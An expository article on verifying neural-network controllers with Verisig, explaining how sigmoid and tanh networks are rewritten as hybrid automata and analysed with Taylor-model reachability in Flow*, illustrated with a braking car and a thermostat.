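# Verifying neural-network controllers by converting them into hybrid automata, and why ReLU networks do not fit

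## Neural-network controllers, hybrid automata and reachable sets

A neural-network controller is a trained neural network that takes measurements from a physical system, called the plant, and computes the commands that steer it. Some of these networks learn a control task from rewards, through reinforcement learning. Engineers train others to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Both kinds are attractive for vehicles and aircraft, where a wrong command can kill people and a test drive checks only the situations that occur during it. Verification aims to prove that the plant never enters an unsafe state from any starting state in a given set.

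*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) proposed obtaining such proofs by rewriting the network as a hybrid automaton, a standard model for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Tools for checking hybrid automata already existed. The method uses a few concepts from control theory and reachability analysis, and the example of a car braking for a wall introduces most of them.

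### The closed loop

The car drives along a straight road towards a wall 50 metres ahead of its starting point. Its state consists of its position s and its velocity v. The equations of motion are s′ = v and v′ = u, where the prime stands for the rate of change over time and u is the commanded acceleration. Every T seconds a network h reads s and v and outputs a new value of u, and the car holds that value until the next reading. With readings at the times t_k = kT, this gives

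u(t) = h(s(t_k), v(t_k)) for t_k ≤ t < t_k + T.

Engineers call this sampled control. Each command changes the motion, which changes the next reading and therefore the next command, so the plant and controller form a closed loop. The network generally receives measurements y = g(x), such as the distances from a laser scanner, rather than the whole state x. For the car, y is the pair (s, v).

Much of the early work on verifying neural networks ignored the control loop and proved only input-output properties of the network, showing that if the inputs satisfy certain constraints, the outputs satisfy others. Suppose someone has proved that the car's network commands −3 m/s² or lower whenever s is at least 40 metres. This does not guarantee safety, because a car that reaches the 40-metre mark at 10 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 10²/(2·3), or about 16.7 metres, to stop, and it has only 10. Sampling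 can also delay the braking. With T = 0.5 seconds, the car covers 5 metres between readings, so if it takes a reading just short of the mark, it may not brake until almost 45 metres.

A network can also violate the property while the loop is safe. For example, it might fail to brake at s = 45 and v = 20, but the car never gets near 20 m/s that far along the road.

For this car, one could calculate by hand how hard the network must brake at each position and velocity, and then prove that it does. But that calculation is already an analysis of the plant, and it is easy only because the plant is so simple. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues write in *Verisig 2.0* that, for plants in general, nobody knows which specification of the network would make the closed loop safe.

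One also cannot simply add the plant to the tools that check networks. These tools use either a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic or an optimiser for linear constraints with some integer variables. In 2019 they could handle networks with several layers of a few hundred neurons each. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the tools cannot express the nonlinear differential equations of a typical plant, though they can handle special cases such as linear systems in discrete time. One could train a second network to approximate the plant and check the two networks together, but it is unclear what a proof about the approximation implies for the real plant.

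The closed-loop problem therefore needs its own statement. Given a set X_0 of initial states and a property ψ that every safe state has, prove that

if x(0) ∈ X_0, then ψ(x(t)) holds for all t ≥ 0.

For the car, X_0 might contain all positions from 0 to 1 metre and all velocities from 9 to 11 m/s, and ψ is the condition s < 50.

### The network as a function

A feedforward network computes its output in layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before it. With L layers,

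h(y) = h_L(h_{L−1}(… h_1(y) …)).

Each hidden layer has the form h_i(y) = a(W_i y + b_i), where W_i is a matrix of weights, b_i is a vector of biases, and a is the activation function, applied to each component separately. Each component is one neuron, and the input to its activation function, the weighted sum plus the bias, is the pre-activation z. The last layer is by convention linear, h_L(y) = W_L y + b_L, though some controllers apply an activation function there too. Verification starts after training, so all weights and biases are known constants.

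Three activation functions matter here:

- the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1;
- the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1;
- the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise, with a corner at z = 0.

For example, a neuron in the car's network might have weight 0.05 on position s, weight 0.1 on velocity v and bias −2. At s = 40 and v = 10, its pre-activation z is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. A sigmoid neuron then outputs 0.731, a tanh neuron 0.762 and a ReLU neuron 1. At the start of the road, with s = 0 and the same velocity, z is −1 and the outputs are 0.269, −0.762 and 0.

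Most tools that check networks in isolation rely on ReLU because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, which the solvers handle well. Verisig works with sigmoid and tanh instead.

### Hybrid automata

The car moves continuously, but its command changes in jumps. A hybrid automaton describes both kinds of change in one model. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, gives the usual definition, which in slightly simplified form has these parts:

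- a finite set of real-valued variables, and a finite set of modes;
- for each mode a flow, that is, the differential equations that the variables obey while the automaton is in that mode;
- for each mode an invariant, a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there;
- jumps from one mode to another, each with a guard, the condition under which the automaton may take the jump, and a reset, which assigns the variables their new values;
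- a set of initial states, where a state is a mode together with a value for every variable.

Henzinger's first example is a thermostat with one variable, the temperature x, and two modes. In mode Off, the flow is x′ = −0.1x and the invariant is x ≥ 18; a jump to On is possible once x < 19. In mode On, the flow is x′ = 5 − 0.1x and the invariant is x ≤ 22; a jump to Off is possible once x > 21. Both resets leave x unchanged. The automaton starts in Off at 20 degrees.

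The temperature then falls as 20e^(−0.1t). After 0.51 time units it passes 19, and the heater may switch on. It must do so by 1.05 time units, when the temperature reaches 18 and a further fall would break the invariant. If it switches on only then, the automaton jumps to On at x = 18, and the temperature climbs as 50 − 32e^(−0.1r), where r is the time since the jump. It passes 21 at r = 0.98 and reaches 22 at r = 1.34. If the heater also switches off as late as possible, the automaton jumps back to Off at 22 degrees, 2.39 time units after the start.

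Each guard overlaps with the invariant of the mode it leaves, so the automaton can switch at any moment within a range. The model is therefore nondeterministic, with infinitely many possible runs from one initial state. This is useful in verification because a proof about the automaton covers every thermostat that switches within that range.

A reset can also change a variable's value. Another of Henzinger's automata models a train on a circular track, with x as its distance from a gate. When the train is 100 metres past the gate, a jump resets x from −100 to some value between 1900 and 4900, because the train is now approaching the gate again. The new value can fall anywhere in that range because the length of the track is known only roughly.

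The braking car needs only one mode, with a clock c and the command u as extra variables. The flow is s′ = v, v′ = u, u′ = 0, c′ = 1, and the invariant is c ≤ T. When c = T, the automaton jumps back into the same mode and sets c := 0 and u := h(s, v). The clock starts at T so that the first reading happens at time zero.

The only difficult part is that last assignment, which contains the entire network. Verisig runs on Flow*, a reachability tool built for polynomial dynamics, and a sigmoid is not a polynomial. But a sigmoid is the solution of a simple differential equation, so Verisig can replace the assignment with a chain of additional modes.

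### Reachable sets and overapproximations

The reachable set of an automaton consists of every state that a run can visit from an initial state. The thermostat's reachable set, which can be found by inspection, consists of all temperatures from 18 to 22 in both modes. A system is safe if its reachable set contains no unsafe states.

Tools cannot in general compute the reachable set of a nonlinear system exactly, because reachability is undecidable for all but simple classes of hybrid automata. They instead compute an overapproximation, a larger set that is easier to work with and is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the overapproximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set, which proves the system safe.

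An enclosure that crosses a safety limit does not prove that the system is unsafe. Suppose a tool encloses the thermostat's temperatures in the interval from 17.5 to 22.4 degrees. This proves that the room never gets hotter than 23 degrees. If the limit is 22.2 degrees, the tool has to report an inconclusive result, although the true maximum is 22 degrees and the thermostat is safe. The enclosure includes states between 22.2 and 22.4 degrees that no run of the system reaches.

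An answer of "Unknown" thus reflects the accuracy of the computation. In the *Verisig 2.0* paper's tool comparison, the older Verisig returned Unknown for an adaptive cruise control with a tanh network, while the newer version proved the property for the same controller and initial states. Showing that a system is unsafe requires a concrete run that ends in an unsafe state, and separate tools called falsifiers search for such runs.

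If the answer is inconclusive, the user can ask for more accuracy. One standard way to get it is to split the initial set into smaller pieces and analyse each separately. Chen (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*, notes that splitting each of n dimensions into N parts leaves N^n boxes to process, so the work grows steeply with the number of variables. It therefore helps to use a representation that loses little accuracy to begin with.

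### Taylor models

The simplest enclosure is a box, with one interval for each variable. Interval arithmetic computes with boxes safely but does not track how the variables depend on each other. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives the example of x/(1 + x), which lies between 1/2 and 2/3 when x is between 1 and 2. Interval arithmetic divides [1, 2] by [2, 3] and gets [1/3, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could take different values.

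This is a serious defect in a closed loop. Suppose the car's network brakes harder the faster the car goes. A box that stores the velocity as [9, 11] and the command as [−4, −2] also contains a car going 11 m/s that brakes at only 2 m/s², a combination the network would not produce. The box loses the link between speed and braking that helps keep the car safe.

A Taylor model keeps most of the dependence. It is a pair (p, I) defined over a bounded domain D, where p is a polynomial and I is an interval called the remainder. It encloses a function f if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. Usually p is the Taylor polynomial of f at the centre of D. Some definitions require this, but the safety argument needs only the enclosure. For example, Chen encloses e^x on [−1, 1] with the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 and the remainder [−0.02266, 0.02266].

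To add two Taylor models over the same domain, one adds the polynomials and adds the remainders:

(p_1, I_1) + (p_2, I_2) = (p_1 + p_2, I_1 + I_2).

To multiply them, one multiplies the polynomials and collects everything else in the new remainder:

(p_1, I_1) · (p_2, I_2) = (p_1 · p_2, B(p_1) · I_2 + B(p_2) · I_1 + I_1 · I_2),

where B(p) is an interval that contains all values of p on D.

On the domain [−1, 1], the models (1 + x, [−0.1, 0.1]) and (2 − x, [0, 0.2]) add up to (3, [−0.1, 0.3]) because the x terms cancel, so the sum lies between 2.9 and 3.3. Plain interval arithmetic would first turn the models into [−0.1, 2.1] and [1, 3.2] and then add these to get [0.9, 5.3], which is eleven times as wide.

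For the product, the polynomial part is (1 + x)(2 − x) = 2 + x − x². On the domain, 1 + x ranges over [0, 2] and 2 − x over [1, 3]. The three parts of the remainder are

- [0, 2] · [0, 0.2] = [0, 0.4],
- [1, 3] · [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.3, 0.3],
- [−0.1, 0.1] · [0, 0.2] = [−0.02, 0.02],

and their sum is [−0.32, 0.72]. Products raise the degree of the polynomial, and a tool has to stop this somewhere. If it allows only degree 1, it removes the term −x², which ranges over [−1, 0], and adds that range to the remainder. The result is (2 + x, [−1.32, 0.72]). It is still a correct enclosure, and a visibly worse one.

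### How Flow* encloses a solution

Flow* applies this arithmetic to differential equations. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, describe the method behind it and demonstrate it on the equation x′ = 1 + x² with initial values x_0 between 0 and 0.5. The tool cuts time into short steps and encloses the solutions over one step at a time. Within a step it first looks for a polynomial in x_0 and t that approximates the solution from every initial value at once. It starts from the constant guess x_0, inserts the guess into the right-hand side of the equation, integrates over time, drops terms of too high a degree, and repeats with the result (this is Picard iteration). With a maximum degree of 4, the first round gives x_0 + t + x_0²t. The second gives

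x_0 + t + x_0²t + x_0t² + t³/3,

and the third changes nothing, so the polynomial is finished.

The polynomial still needs a remainder interval that provably covers its error. Flow* guesses one, say [−1, 1], and runs the polynomial and this interval together through the same integration again. In the example, with a step of 0.2 time units, the resulting interval is [−0.6, 0.82]. Because it lies inside the guess, a fixed-point argument guarantees that the enclosure contains the true solutions. The smaller interval is valid too, and further rounds can tighten it. If the result had not fit inside the guess, the tool would have had to try a wider guess or a shorter step. The Taylor model, evaluated at the end of the step, becomes the initial set for the next step. The chain of enclosures is called a flowpipe.

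After each step, Flow* also checks whether the current piece of the flowpipe intersects a guard. If it does, Flow* encloses the part that satisfies the guard, applies the reset, and continues in the new mode. That part is usually not a Taylor model itself, so Flow* shrinks the ranges of initial values and times to those that could lead to the guard, temporarily converts the set into a simpler geometric shape, or does both.

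Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan explain in *Flow* that the tool's user sets a time horizon and a maximum number of jumps, and that the flowpipe covers everything reachable within those limits. The formal problem covers all t ≥ 0, but a flowpipe over ten seconds proves safety only for those ten seconds. That is enough for a car that has to stop before a wall and then stays put, but not for a controller that runs all day.

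### The wrapping effect

Each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, so any excess carries over. Neher and colleagues illustrate this with the square [0, √2] × [0, √2], which has area 2. Rotating it clockwise by 45 degrees about the origin moves its corners to (0, 0), (1, −1), (2, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest upright box around the rotated square is [0, 2] × [−1, 1], which has area 4, so half of the box lies outside the square.

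A method that stores only upright boxes must take this box as its new initial set. Turning it another 45 degrees and wrapping it again doubles the area to 8. After eight 45-degree turns, the original square would be back where it began, but the computed box would be 256 times too large, an error known as the wrapping effect. Rotations are common in control, since any undamped oscillation turns its set of states this way, and after enough steps the enclosure can become so large that the computation breaks down.

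A Taylor model describes the rotated square exactly, because the square's two coordinates are linear polynomials in the original ones and the remainder is zero. Wrapping still occurs when the remainder is not zero, because the remainder is an interval and is wrapped again at every step. This does little harm while the remainder is small, but once it makes up a large part of the set, Taylor-model arithmetic is hardly better than interval arithmetic. A neural network in the loop makes the remainder grow faster, because the enclosure has to pass through every layer each time the controller reads the state, and each neuron adds its own approximation error.

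## How a sigmoid network becomes a hybrid automaton

Ivanov and colleagues replace the braking car's assignment u := h(s, v) with additional modes in which the neurons' values change continuously, according to polynomial differential equations. When the automaton leaves these modes, u equals the network's output.

### The sigmoid as a motion in time

The derivative of the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is

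σ′(z) = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))².

This is the product of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is σ(z), and e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 1 − σ(z). Therefore

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

The formula for the slope no longer contains an exponential. It gives the slope at any point from the sigmoid's value there, with one subtraction and one multiplication. At z = 1, for example, the value is 0.731 and the slope is 0.731 · (1 − 0.731), or about 0.197.

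The equation describes how the sigmoid changes with its input, whereas the equations in an automaton's modes describe change over time. Treating z as time, starting from σ(0) = 0.5 and stopping when z reaches the neuron's pre-activation, would require a separate stopping time for each neuron, and time would have to run backwards for negative pre-activations. Verification also covers a range of pre-activations at once, so even one neuron would have no single stopping time.

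Ivanov and colleagues instead introduce an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1 for every neuron. They hold the pre-activation z constant and define

g(t, z) = σ(tz).

At t = 0 this is σ(0) = 0.5, whatever z is. At t = 1 it is σ(z), the neuron's output. By the chain rule, the rate of change in between is z · σ′(tz), and inserting the formula for σ′ gives

dg/dt = z · g · (1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(z).

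The function g is a proxy for the neuron, and t is the proxy time. The sign of the pre-activation determines whether g rises or falls from 0.5, and the larger its magnitude, the faster g moves.

The sigmoid neuron in the braking car's network had the pre-activation z = 1 at s = 40 and v = 10. Its proxy starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.562 at t = 0.25, 0.622 at t = 0.5, 0.679 at t = 0.75 and 0.731 at t = 1. With z = −1 it falls from 0.5 to 0.269 in the same time, and with z = 0 it stays at 0.5. The controller uses only the value at t = 1.

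This encoding is useful when z ranges over a set, because Flow* can already compute how a set of states evolves under a polynomial differential equation. The set of values of g at t = 1 is then the set of outputs the neuron can produce. For a single pre-activation, it would be simpler to evaluate the sigmoid directly.

The right-hand side, zg − zg², has degree three because z is also a variable in the automaton. Ivanov and colleagues call the equation quadratic, which is true only if z is treated as a constant. Flow* can still handle it because it accepts polynomials of any degree. For a tool limited to quadratic equations, one could add the product p = zg as another variable, which gives the quadratic equations g′ = p(1 − g) and p′ = p(z − p). *Discovering Polynomial and Quadratic Structure in Nonlinear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) uses this kind of substitution to turn x′ = σ(ax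 + b), a system whose equation of motion is itself a sigmoid neuron, into two quadratic equations.

The hyperbolic tangent works in almost the same way. Its derivative is 1 − tanh²(z), so the proxy g(t, z) = tanh(tz) satisfies

dg/dt = z · (1 − g²), with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = tanh(z).

Only the right-hand side and the starting value differ. With z = 1, the proxy rises from 0 to 0.762. The construction needs such a polynomial equation for every activation function in the network, but some activation functions don't have one.

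### One layer, one mode

All neurons in a layer start their proxies at the same value and finish at the same moment, t = 1. A single mode can therefore compute the whole layer. For a layer with N neurons, it needs a variable g_j for the value of each neuron and a variable z_j for its pre-activation. The flow is

g_j′ = z_j · g_j · (1 − g_j), z_j′ = 0, t′ = 1,

for j from 1 to N. The invariant is t ≤ 1, and the guard for leaving is t = 1. The mode thus lasts exactly one unit of proxy time. In the thermostat, guards and invariants overlapped and left the moment of switching open, but here the automaton has no choice.

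When t reaches 1, the variables g_1, …, g_N hold the layer's outputs. The next layer needs a weighted sum of them plus a bias for each of its neurons, and the reset computes these sums. Writing g and z for the lists of all g_j and all z_j, the jump into the mode for layer i + 1 makes the assignments

z := W_{i+1} g + b_{i+1}, g := 0.5, t := 0.

All three take effect together, and the right-hand sides use the values from before the jump. So z receives sums of the old layer's outputs, even though the same jump resets every g_j to 0.5 to start the new layer.

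The pre-activations need their own variables because each pre-activation in the new layer depends on all the outputs of the old layer, and the jump overwrites those outputs. The automaton must store the pre-activations before it loses the old outputs, and hold them constant while the values of the new neurons change.

The weights and biases appear only in the resets, as linear maps. The network's nonlinearity appears only in the flow, which is the same for every sigmoid layer. Each layer has its own mode, so a network can also mix activation functions. A tanh layer uses the tanh flow, and the reset leading into it sets g to 0 instead of 0.5.

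### The complete automaton

The full construction adds a mode at each end. Mode q_0 receives the inputs, mode q_L holds the output, and the modes q_1 to q_{L−1} in between compute the hidden layers. For a network with L layers, of which the last is linear and has one output u, the automaton looks like this:

| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Guard for leaving | Reset on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q_0 | t′ = 1, all else constant | t ≤ 0 | t = 0 | z := W_1 g + b_1, g := 0.5, t := 0 |
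| q_i, for i = 1, …, L−2 | g_j′ = z_j g_j (1 − g_j), t′ = 1, all else constant | t ≤ 1 | t = 1 | z := W_{i+1} g + b_{i+1}, g := 0.5, t := 0 |
| q_{L−1} | as in q_i | t ≤ 1 | t = 1 | u := W_L g + b_L, t := 0 |
| q_L | all constant | t ≤ 0 | none | none |

A run starts in q_0 with t = 0 and the network's inputs stored in the variables g, which are free at that point. Because t would immediately rise above 0, the automaton must leave q_0 without spending any time there. The mode exists only so that its reset can turn the inputs into the first layer's pre-activations.

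The automaton has L + 1 modes and 2N + 2 variables: the N neuron values, the N pre-activations, the output u and the proxy time t. If the layers differ in width, N is the number of neurons in the widest layer. Each additional output adds one variable.

Every layer reuses the same variables, so a deeper network needs more modes but no more variables. A network with ten hidden layers of 128 neurons has 1,280 hidden neurons, but its automaton has 12 modes and 258 variables. With 20 such layers, the automaton would have 22 modes and still 258 variables. Width increases the computation more than depth does, because each additional neuron in the widest layer adds two variables that Flow* has to track.

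If the last layer has an activation function, the automaton needs one more mode that integrates. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verify a small racing car's steering controllers, which use tanh in every layer, including the last. The controllers multiply the final tanh by 15, so the steering angle lies between −15 and 15 degrees. In the automaton, a mode computes this last tanh and the reset after it multiplies the result by 15.

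Ivanov and colleagues present the construction for fully connected networks but state that it also applies to other common kinds. A convolutional layer, for example, applies the same few weights at every position of an image. This is still a matrix multiplication followed by an activation function, so the construction applies to it too. In the racing-car paper, however, they avoid convolutional networks because tools have to unroll each convolutional layer into a fully connected one with many neurons.

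### Two slips in the printed resets

The table corrects two details of the automaton that Ivanov and colleagues published in 2019. One is a harmless indexing error. They give the jump from q_i to q_{i+1} the matrix W_i and the bias b_i, starting from i = 0, but a network has no layer 0. The matrix must belong to the layer the automaton computes next, so the index should be i + 1.

The other problem is that the final jump, as printed, does not reset the proxy time t. The guard for entering q_L is t = 1, and the reset only assigns u := W_L g + b_L, so t is still 1 when the automaton enters q_L. This violates the invariant of q_L, which is t ≤ 0. The paper's definition of a hybrid system requires every reset to land inside the invariant of the new mode.

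On a literal reading, the automaton can therefore never enter q_L, so the reachable set of u in that mode would be empty whatever the network computes. This error is dangerous in a safety proof because an empty set contains no unsafe outputs, so every network would pass.

Having the final jump also assign t := 0, as all the earlier jumps do, fixes the problem. Relaxing the invariant of q_L to t ≤ 1 would also work. Both slips appear in the 2018 preprint by Ivanov and colleagues and remain in the journal version, *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021). They affect the written definition, not the idea, and the proof of equivalence works once the resets are corrected.

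### Why the automaton and the network agree exactly

Let Y be a set of inputs. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the possible values of u in mode q_L are exactly the outputs h(y) for y in Y. The proof follows one input y through the automaton, layer by layer.

For a single neuron with a fixed z, the function σ(tz) solves g′ = z · g · (1 − g) with g(0) = 0.5. It is the only solution, because the right-hand side is a polynomial in g and therefore locally Lipschitz. So whenever the automaton spends one unit of proxy time in a sigmoid mode, each g_j must end at σ(z_j).

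In q_0, the variables g hold y, and the reset sets z to W_1 y + b_1. At the end of q_1, g therefore equals σ(W_1 y + b_1), the output h_1(y) of the first hidden layer.

Suppose that g holds the correct output of layer i at the end of mode q_i. The reset sets z to W_{i+1} g + b_{i+1}, which are the correct pre-activations of layer i + 1. One unit of proxy time later, g holds the sigmoid of these numbers, which is the correct output of layer i + 1. By induction, g is correct at the end of every hidden layer. The last reset sets u to W_L g + b_L, which is h(y).

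Each y thus produces one run, which ends with u = h(y). Letting y range over all of Y gives exactly the outputs that the network can produce from Y. If the automaton missed some outputs, a proof about it would not cover the network. If it produced extra ones, the conversion alone could make a safe controller look unsafe.

The neurons' intermediate values do not affect the plant either. While the proxies move from 0.5 to their final values, g contains numbers that no layer of the network outputs, but u receives its new value only in the last jump.

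### A network with two hidden neurons

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the construction with a network small enough to check by hand. It has inputs y_1 and y_2, two sigmoid neurons in one hidden layer, and a linear output:

u = 3 · σ(0.3y_1 + 0.2y_2 + 0.1) + 5 · σ(0.1y_1 + 0.5y_2 + 0.2).

The first input lies in [2, 3] and the second in [1, 2]. With L = 2 and N = 2, the automaton has three modes (q_0, q_1 and q_2) and six variables (g_1, g_2, z_1, z_2, u and t).

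Take the input (2, 1). The automaton starts in q_0 with g_1 = 2 and g_2 = 1. The jump to q_1 sets

z_1 := 0.3 · 2 + 0.2 · 1 + 0.1 = 0.9,

z_2 := 0.1 · 2 + 0.5 · 1 + 0.2 = 0.9,

and puts both neurons at 0.5. They then move together, because their pre-activations happen to be equal. Halfway through, at t = 0.5, both are at 0.611, and at t = 1 they reach 0.711. The jump to q_2 sets u := 3 · 0.711 + 5 · 0.711, which is about 5.69.

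From the input (3, 2), the pre-activations are 1.4 and 1.5. The neurons end at 0.802 and 0.818, and u is about 6.49.

These two runs determine the whole output range. All the weights are positive and the sigmoid is increasing, so u is smallest when both inputs are smallest and largest when both are largest. Since u varies continuously with the inputs, it takes every value in between, and its reachable set in q_2 is the interval from about 5.69 to about 6.49.

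Such shortcuts fail in most networks. If some weights are negative, raising an input can raise one neuron's contribution and lower another's, and after a few layers the signs of the weights no longer determine which inputs produce the extreme outputs. A reachability tool then has to compute the set of possible outputs.

### Where error enters

The conversion is exact, but a tool introduces error when it encloses the automaton's reachable set. A variant of the example shows how much this error depends on the form of the enclosure.

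If the output weight 5 is changed to −5, u increases with y_1 and decreases with y_2, as one can check from the slopes of the two sigmoids over the input range. The output is therefore smallest at the input (2, 2), where it is about −1.76, and largest at (3, 1), where it is about −1.35.

Suppose a tool stores only one interval for each pre-activation, [0.9, 1.4] for z_1 and [0.9, 1.5] for z_2. Both intervals are correct, but to bound u from below the tool combines z_1 = 0.9 with z_2 = 1.5. No input produces this pair, because z_1 = 0.9 occurs only at (2, 1), where z_2 is also 0.9. The resulting range for u is about −1.96 to −1.15, almost twice as wide as the true one. A Taylor model avoids this loss of precision at the jump into q_1 because it stores z_1 and z_2 as polynomials in y_1 and y_2.

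The integration adds an error of its own. When Flow* applies Picard iteration to the proxy equation, starting from the constant guess 0.5, the first round gives 0.5 + zt/4 and the second gives

0.5 + zt/4 − z³t³/48.

If Flow* stopped at the cubic term and covered the whole unit of proxy time in one step, it would approximate the neuron's output by 0.5 + z/4 − z³/48. For z = 1 this gives 0.729, close to the true value of 0.731. For z = 3 it gives 0.688, while the true value is 0.953. Flow* can take shorter steps and use more terms, and its remainder interval always covers the remaining error. But the output of a neuron with a large pre-activation changes quickly, so Flow* needs either more computation or a wider remainder interval.

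In *Demo*, a two-page description of the tool, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019) report that they kept the norm of one controller's sigmoid weights below 1 during training. The constraint improved training, but they say it mattered more because Flow* bounds the error of each integration step with interval analysis, and larger weights add uncertainty to every step. Flow* can therefore enclose one network's outputs much more tightly than another's, even though each network is exactly equivalent to its own automaton.

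### Joining the network to the plant

In the closed loop, the network's automaton has to exchange values with the plant's automaton. Ivanov and colleagues connect the two with jumps they call glue transitions. One leads from each plant mode to q_0, and another leads from q_L back to the plant mode.

The braking car has a single plant mode, which we can name Drive. Suppose its network has two hidden layers, so L = 3. The automaton that joins them has the modes Drive, q_0, q_1, q_2 and q_3, and one control period proceeds as follows:

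1. In Drive, the car moves and the clock c runs as before, while the neuron variables and the proxy time t stand still.
2. When c = T, the automaton jumps to q_0. The reset copies the measurements into the network's input variables, g_1 := s and g_2 := v, and sets t := 0.
3. The automaton passes through q_0, q_1 and q_2 and arrives in q_3 with the new command in u. In all these modes s′ = 0, v′ = 0 and c′ = 0.
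4. The automaton jumps from q_3 back to Drive and sets c := 0. The car now moves with the new command.

The loop therefore has two clocks, and each runs only while the other is stopped. The journal article calls them t_NN, which measures proxy time inside the network, and t_Plant, which measures physical time. In the car's automaton they are t and c respectively, though c resets to zero every period.

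Without the pause, the model would greatly overstate how far the car moves while the network computes a command. The two hidden layers take two units of proxy time, which corresponds to nothing in the car. If physical time advanced by one second per unit, a car going 10 m/s would travel 20 metres during each computation, although the real network takes a tiny fraction of a second.

With the pause, the plant receives exactly the command h(s, v), where s and v are the position and velocity at the moment of the reading. The automaton visits the same positions and velocities as the sampled loop, so a proof that the automaton never reaches s ≥ 50 also holds for the original car and controller.

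The pause assumes that the network computes its output instantly. Ivanov and colleagues note in the journal article that a model of the computing time would also need a zero-order hold on the network's output, which keeps each command in force until the next one is ready. For the car, one could store the new command in a separate variable and copy it into u a few milliseconds later, letting the car drive on under the old command until then.

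The guard of the jump from Drive to q_0 determines when the controller acts. If the guard is c = T, the controller runs at fixed intervals. A different guard could run it in response to an event, such as the car passing a marker on the road.

The glue can also rescale the inputs. Networks are often trained on inputs of similar size, and if the designer trained this one on positions between 0 and 1, the reset would be g_1 := s/50 instead of g_1 := s. Verisig's user has to supply these guards and resets, along with the network, the plant's automaton and the safety property. The tool then generates the combined automaton as an input file for Flow*.

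Some measurements need more than a simple reset. The racing car steers by a laser scanner, and the distance the scanner measures along a ray depends on which wall the ray hits, so the measurement model has several cases. If the car's position is uncertain, the same ray may hit different walls in different runs. The automaton then branches, and Flow* has to follow each branch separately.

Some plants also contain a function that has to be computed by integration, as the sigmoid is. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to gather momentum to climb a hill, the velocity changes in discrete steps by an amount that contains a cosine. Flow* accepts a cosine in a mode's differential equations but not in a jump. In the tool description, Ivanov and colleagues therefore add a plant mode that computes the cosine by integration. Like the neurons' integration, this takes time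 and can add error.

Combining the network and the car in one automaton improves accuracy. The car's position and velocity stay constant while the network computes, but they remain part of the set that Flow* propagates through the modes. The Taylor models express the neurons, the command and the car's state in the same underlying variables, so when the automaton returns to Drive, the enclosure still links each command to the corresponding velocity, up to the remainder.

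The drawback is that Flow* has to integrate the proxy time as well as the physical time. Analysing ten seconds of driving with T = 0.5 takes 20 control periods, each with half a second of driving, two units of proxy time and five jumps. In total, Flow* has to handle 100 jumps and integrate over 50 units of time, and the car moves during only 10 of those units.

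## Which activation functions can be written as differential equations

The conversion worked for the sigmoid because its rate of change along proxy time depends only on the neuron's value g and its pre-activation z, and the automaton tracks both. Many other activation functions have no differential equation in g and z alone, but some have one if the automaton also tracks another quantity.

### The closure condition

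An activation function a fits the construction if there are finitely many quantities w_1, …, w_m such that, for every pre-activation z,

dw_i/dt = p_i(w_1, …, w_m, z, t), w_i(0) = q_i(z), w_1(1) = a(z),

where all the p_i and q_i are polynomials. The quantity w_1 becomes the neuron's output, and the others are helpers. The system has to be closed, which means that the right-hand sides contain nothing except z, t and quantities that have equations of their own. The same polynomials must also work for every z, because the tool processes a whole range of pre-activations at once. For the sigmoid, m is 1 and q_1 is the constant 0.5.

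Polynomials are the simplest case, but in practice the equations can use any function the tool supports. Flow*, for example, supports cosine in a mode's flow but not inverse tangent. Ivanov and colleagues therefore set the slip angle in their racing car's equations of motion to zero, which they consider harmless at low speeds.

A helper can often get round such a gap. Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016), in *On the Functions Generated by the General Purpose Analog Computer*, show how this works for the inverse tangent. The derivative of arctan(x) is 1/(1 + x²), which is not a polynomial, so they treat it as a new variable h. The derivative of h is −2x/(1 + x²)², or −2xh², which is a polynomial in x and h. Along proxy time x becomes tz, and the closed system is

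y′ = zh, h′ = −2tz²h², with y(0) = 0 and h(0) = 1.

At t = 1, y equals arctan(z).

In *Abstraction of Elementary Hybrid Systems by Variable Transformation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2014) turn this trick into a general procedure for hybrid automata. They replace every non-polynomial term with a new variable, differentiate that variable, and repeat the step for any new non-polynomial terms this produces. The procedure ends for all functions built from arithmetic, rational powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines and cosines, and it adds at most three variables for each non-polynomial term in the original equations. For example, an equation with the right-hand side ln(2 + sin x) needs four new variables, for the logarithm, sin x, cos x and 1/(2 + sin x).

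The new equations match the old ones only if every helper starts at the right value. A helper such as e^(−x) has a different starting value for each initial x, and no polynomial expresses that relation exactly, so Liu and colleagues have to enclose it, for example with a Taylor polynomial and an error interval. Proxy time avoids this problem because the argument tz is 0 for every neuron at t = 0, so a helper that is a function of tz starts at a known number whatever the pre-activation is.

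### Softplus, Swish and GELU

The published tool supports only sigmoid and tanh networks, according to its description on the Assured Autonomy website. The equations for softplus, Swish and GELU are derived from the closure condition, and a user would have to add them to the tool.

**Softplus** is ln(1 + e^z), a rounded version of ReLU. Its derivative is the sigmoid, which already has an equation, so one helper is enough. With s for softplus(tz) and g for σ(tz), the chain rule gives

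s′ = zg, g′ = zg(1 − g), with s(0) = ln 2 and g(0) = 0.5.

For z = 1, s rises from 0.693 to 1.313.

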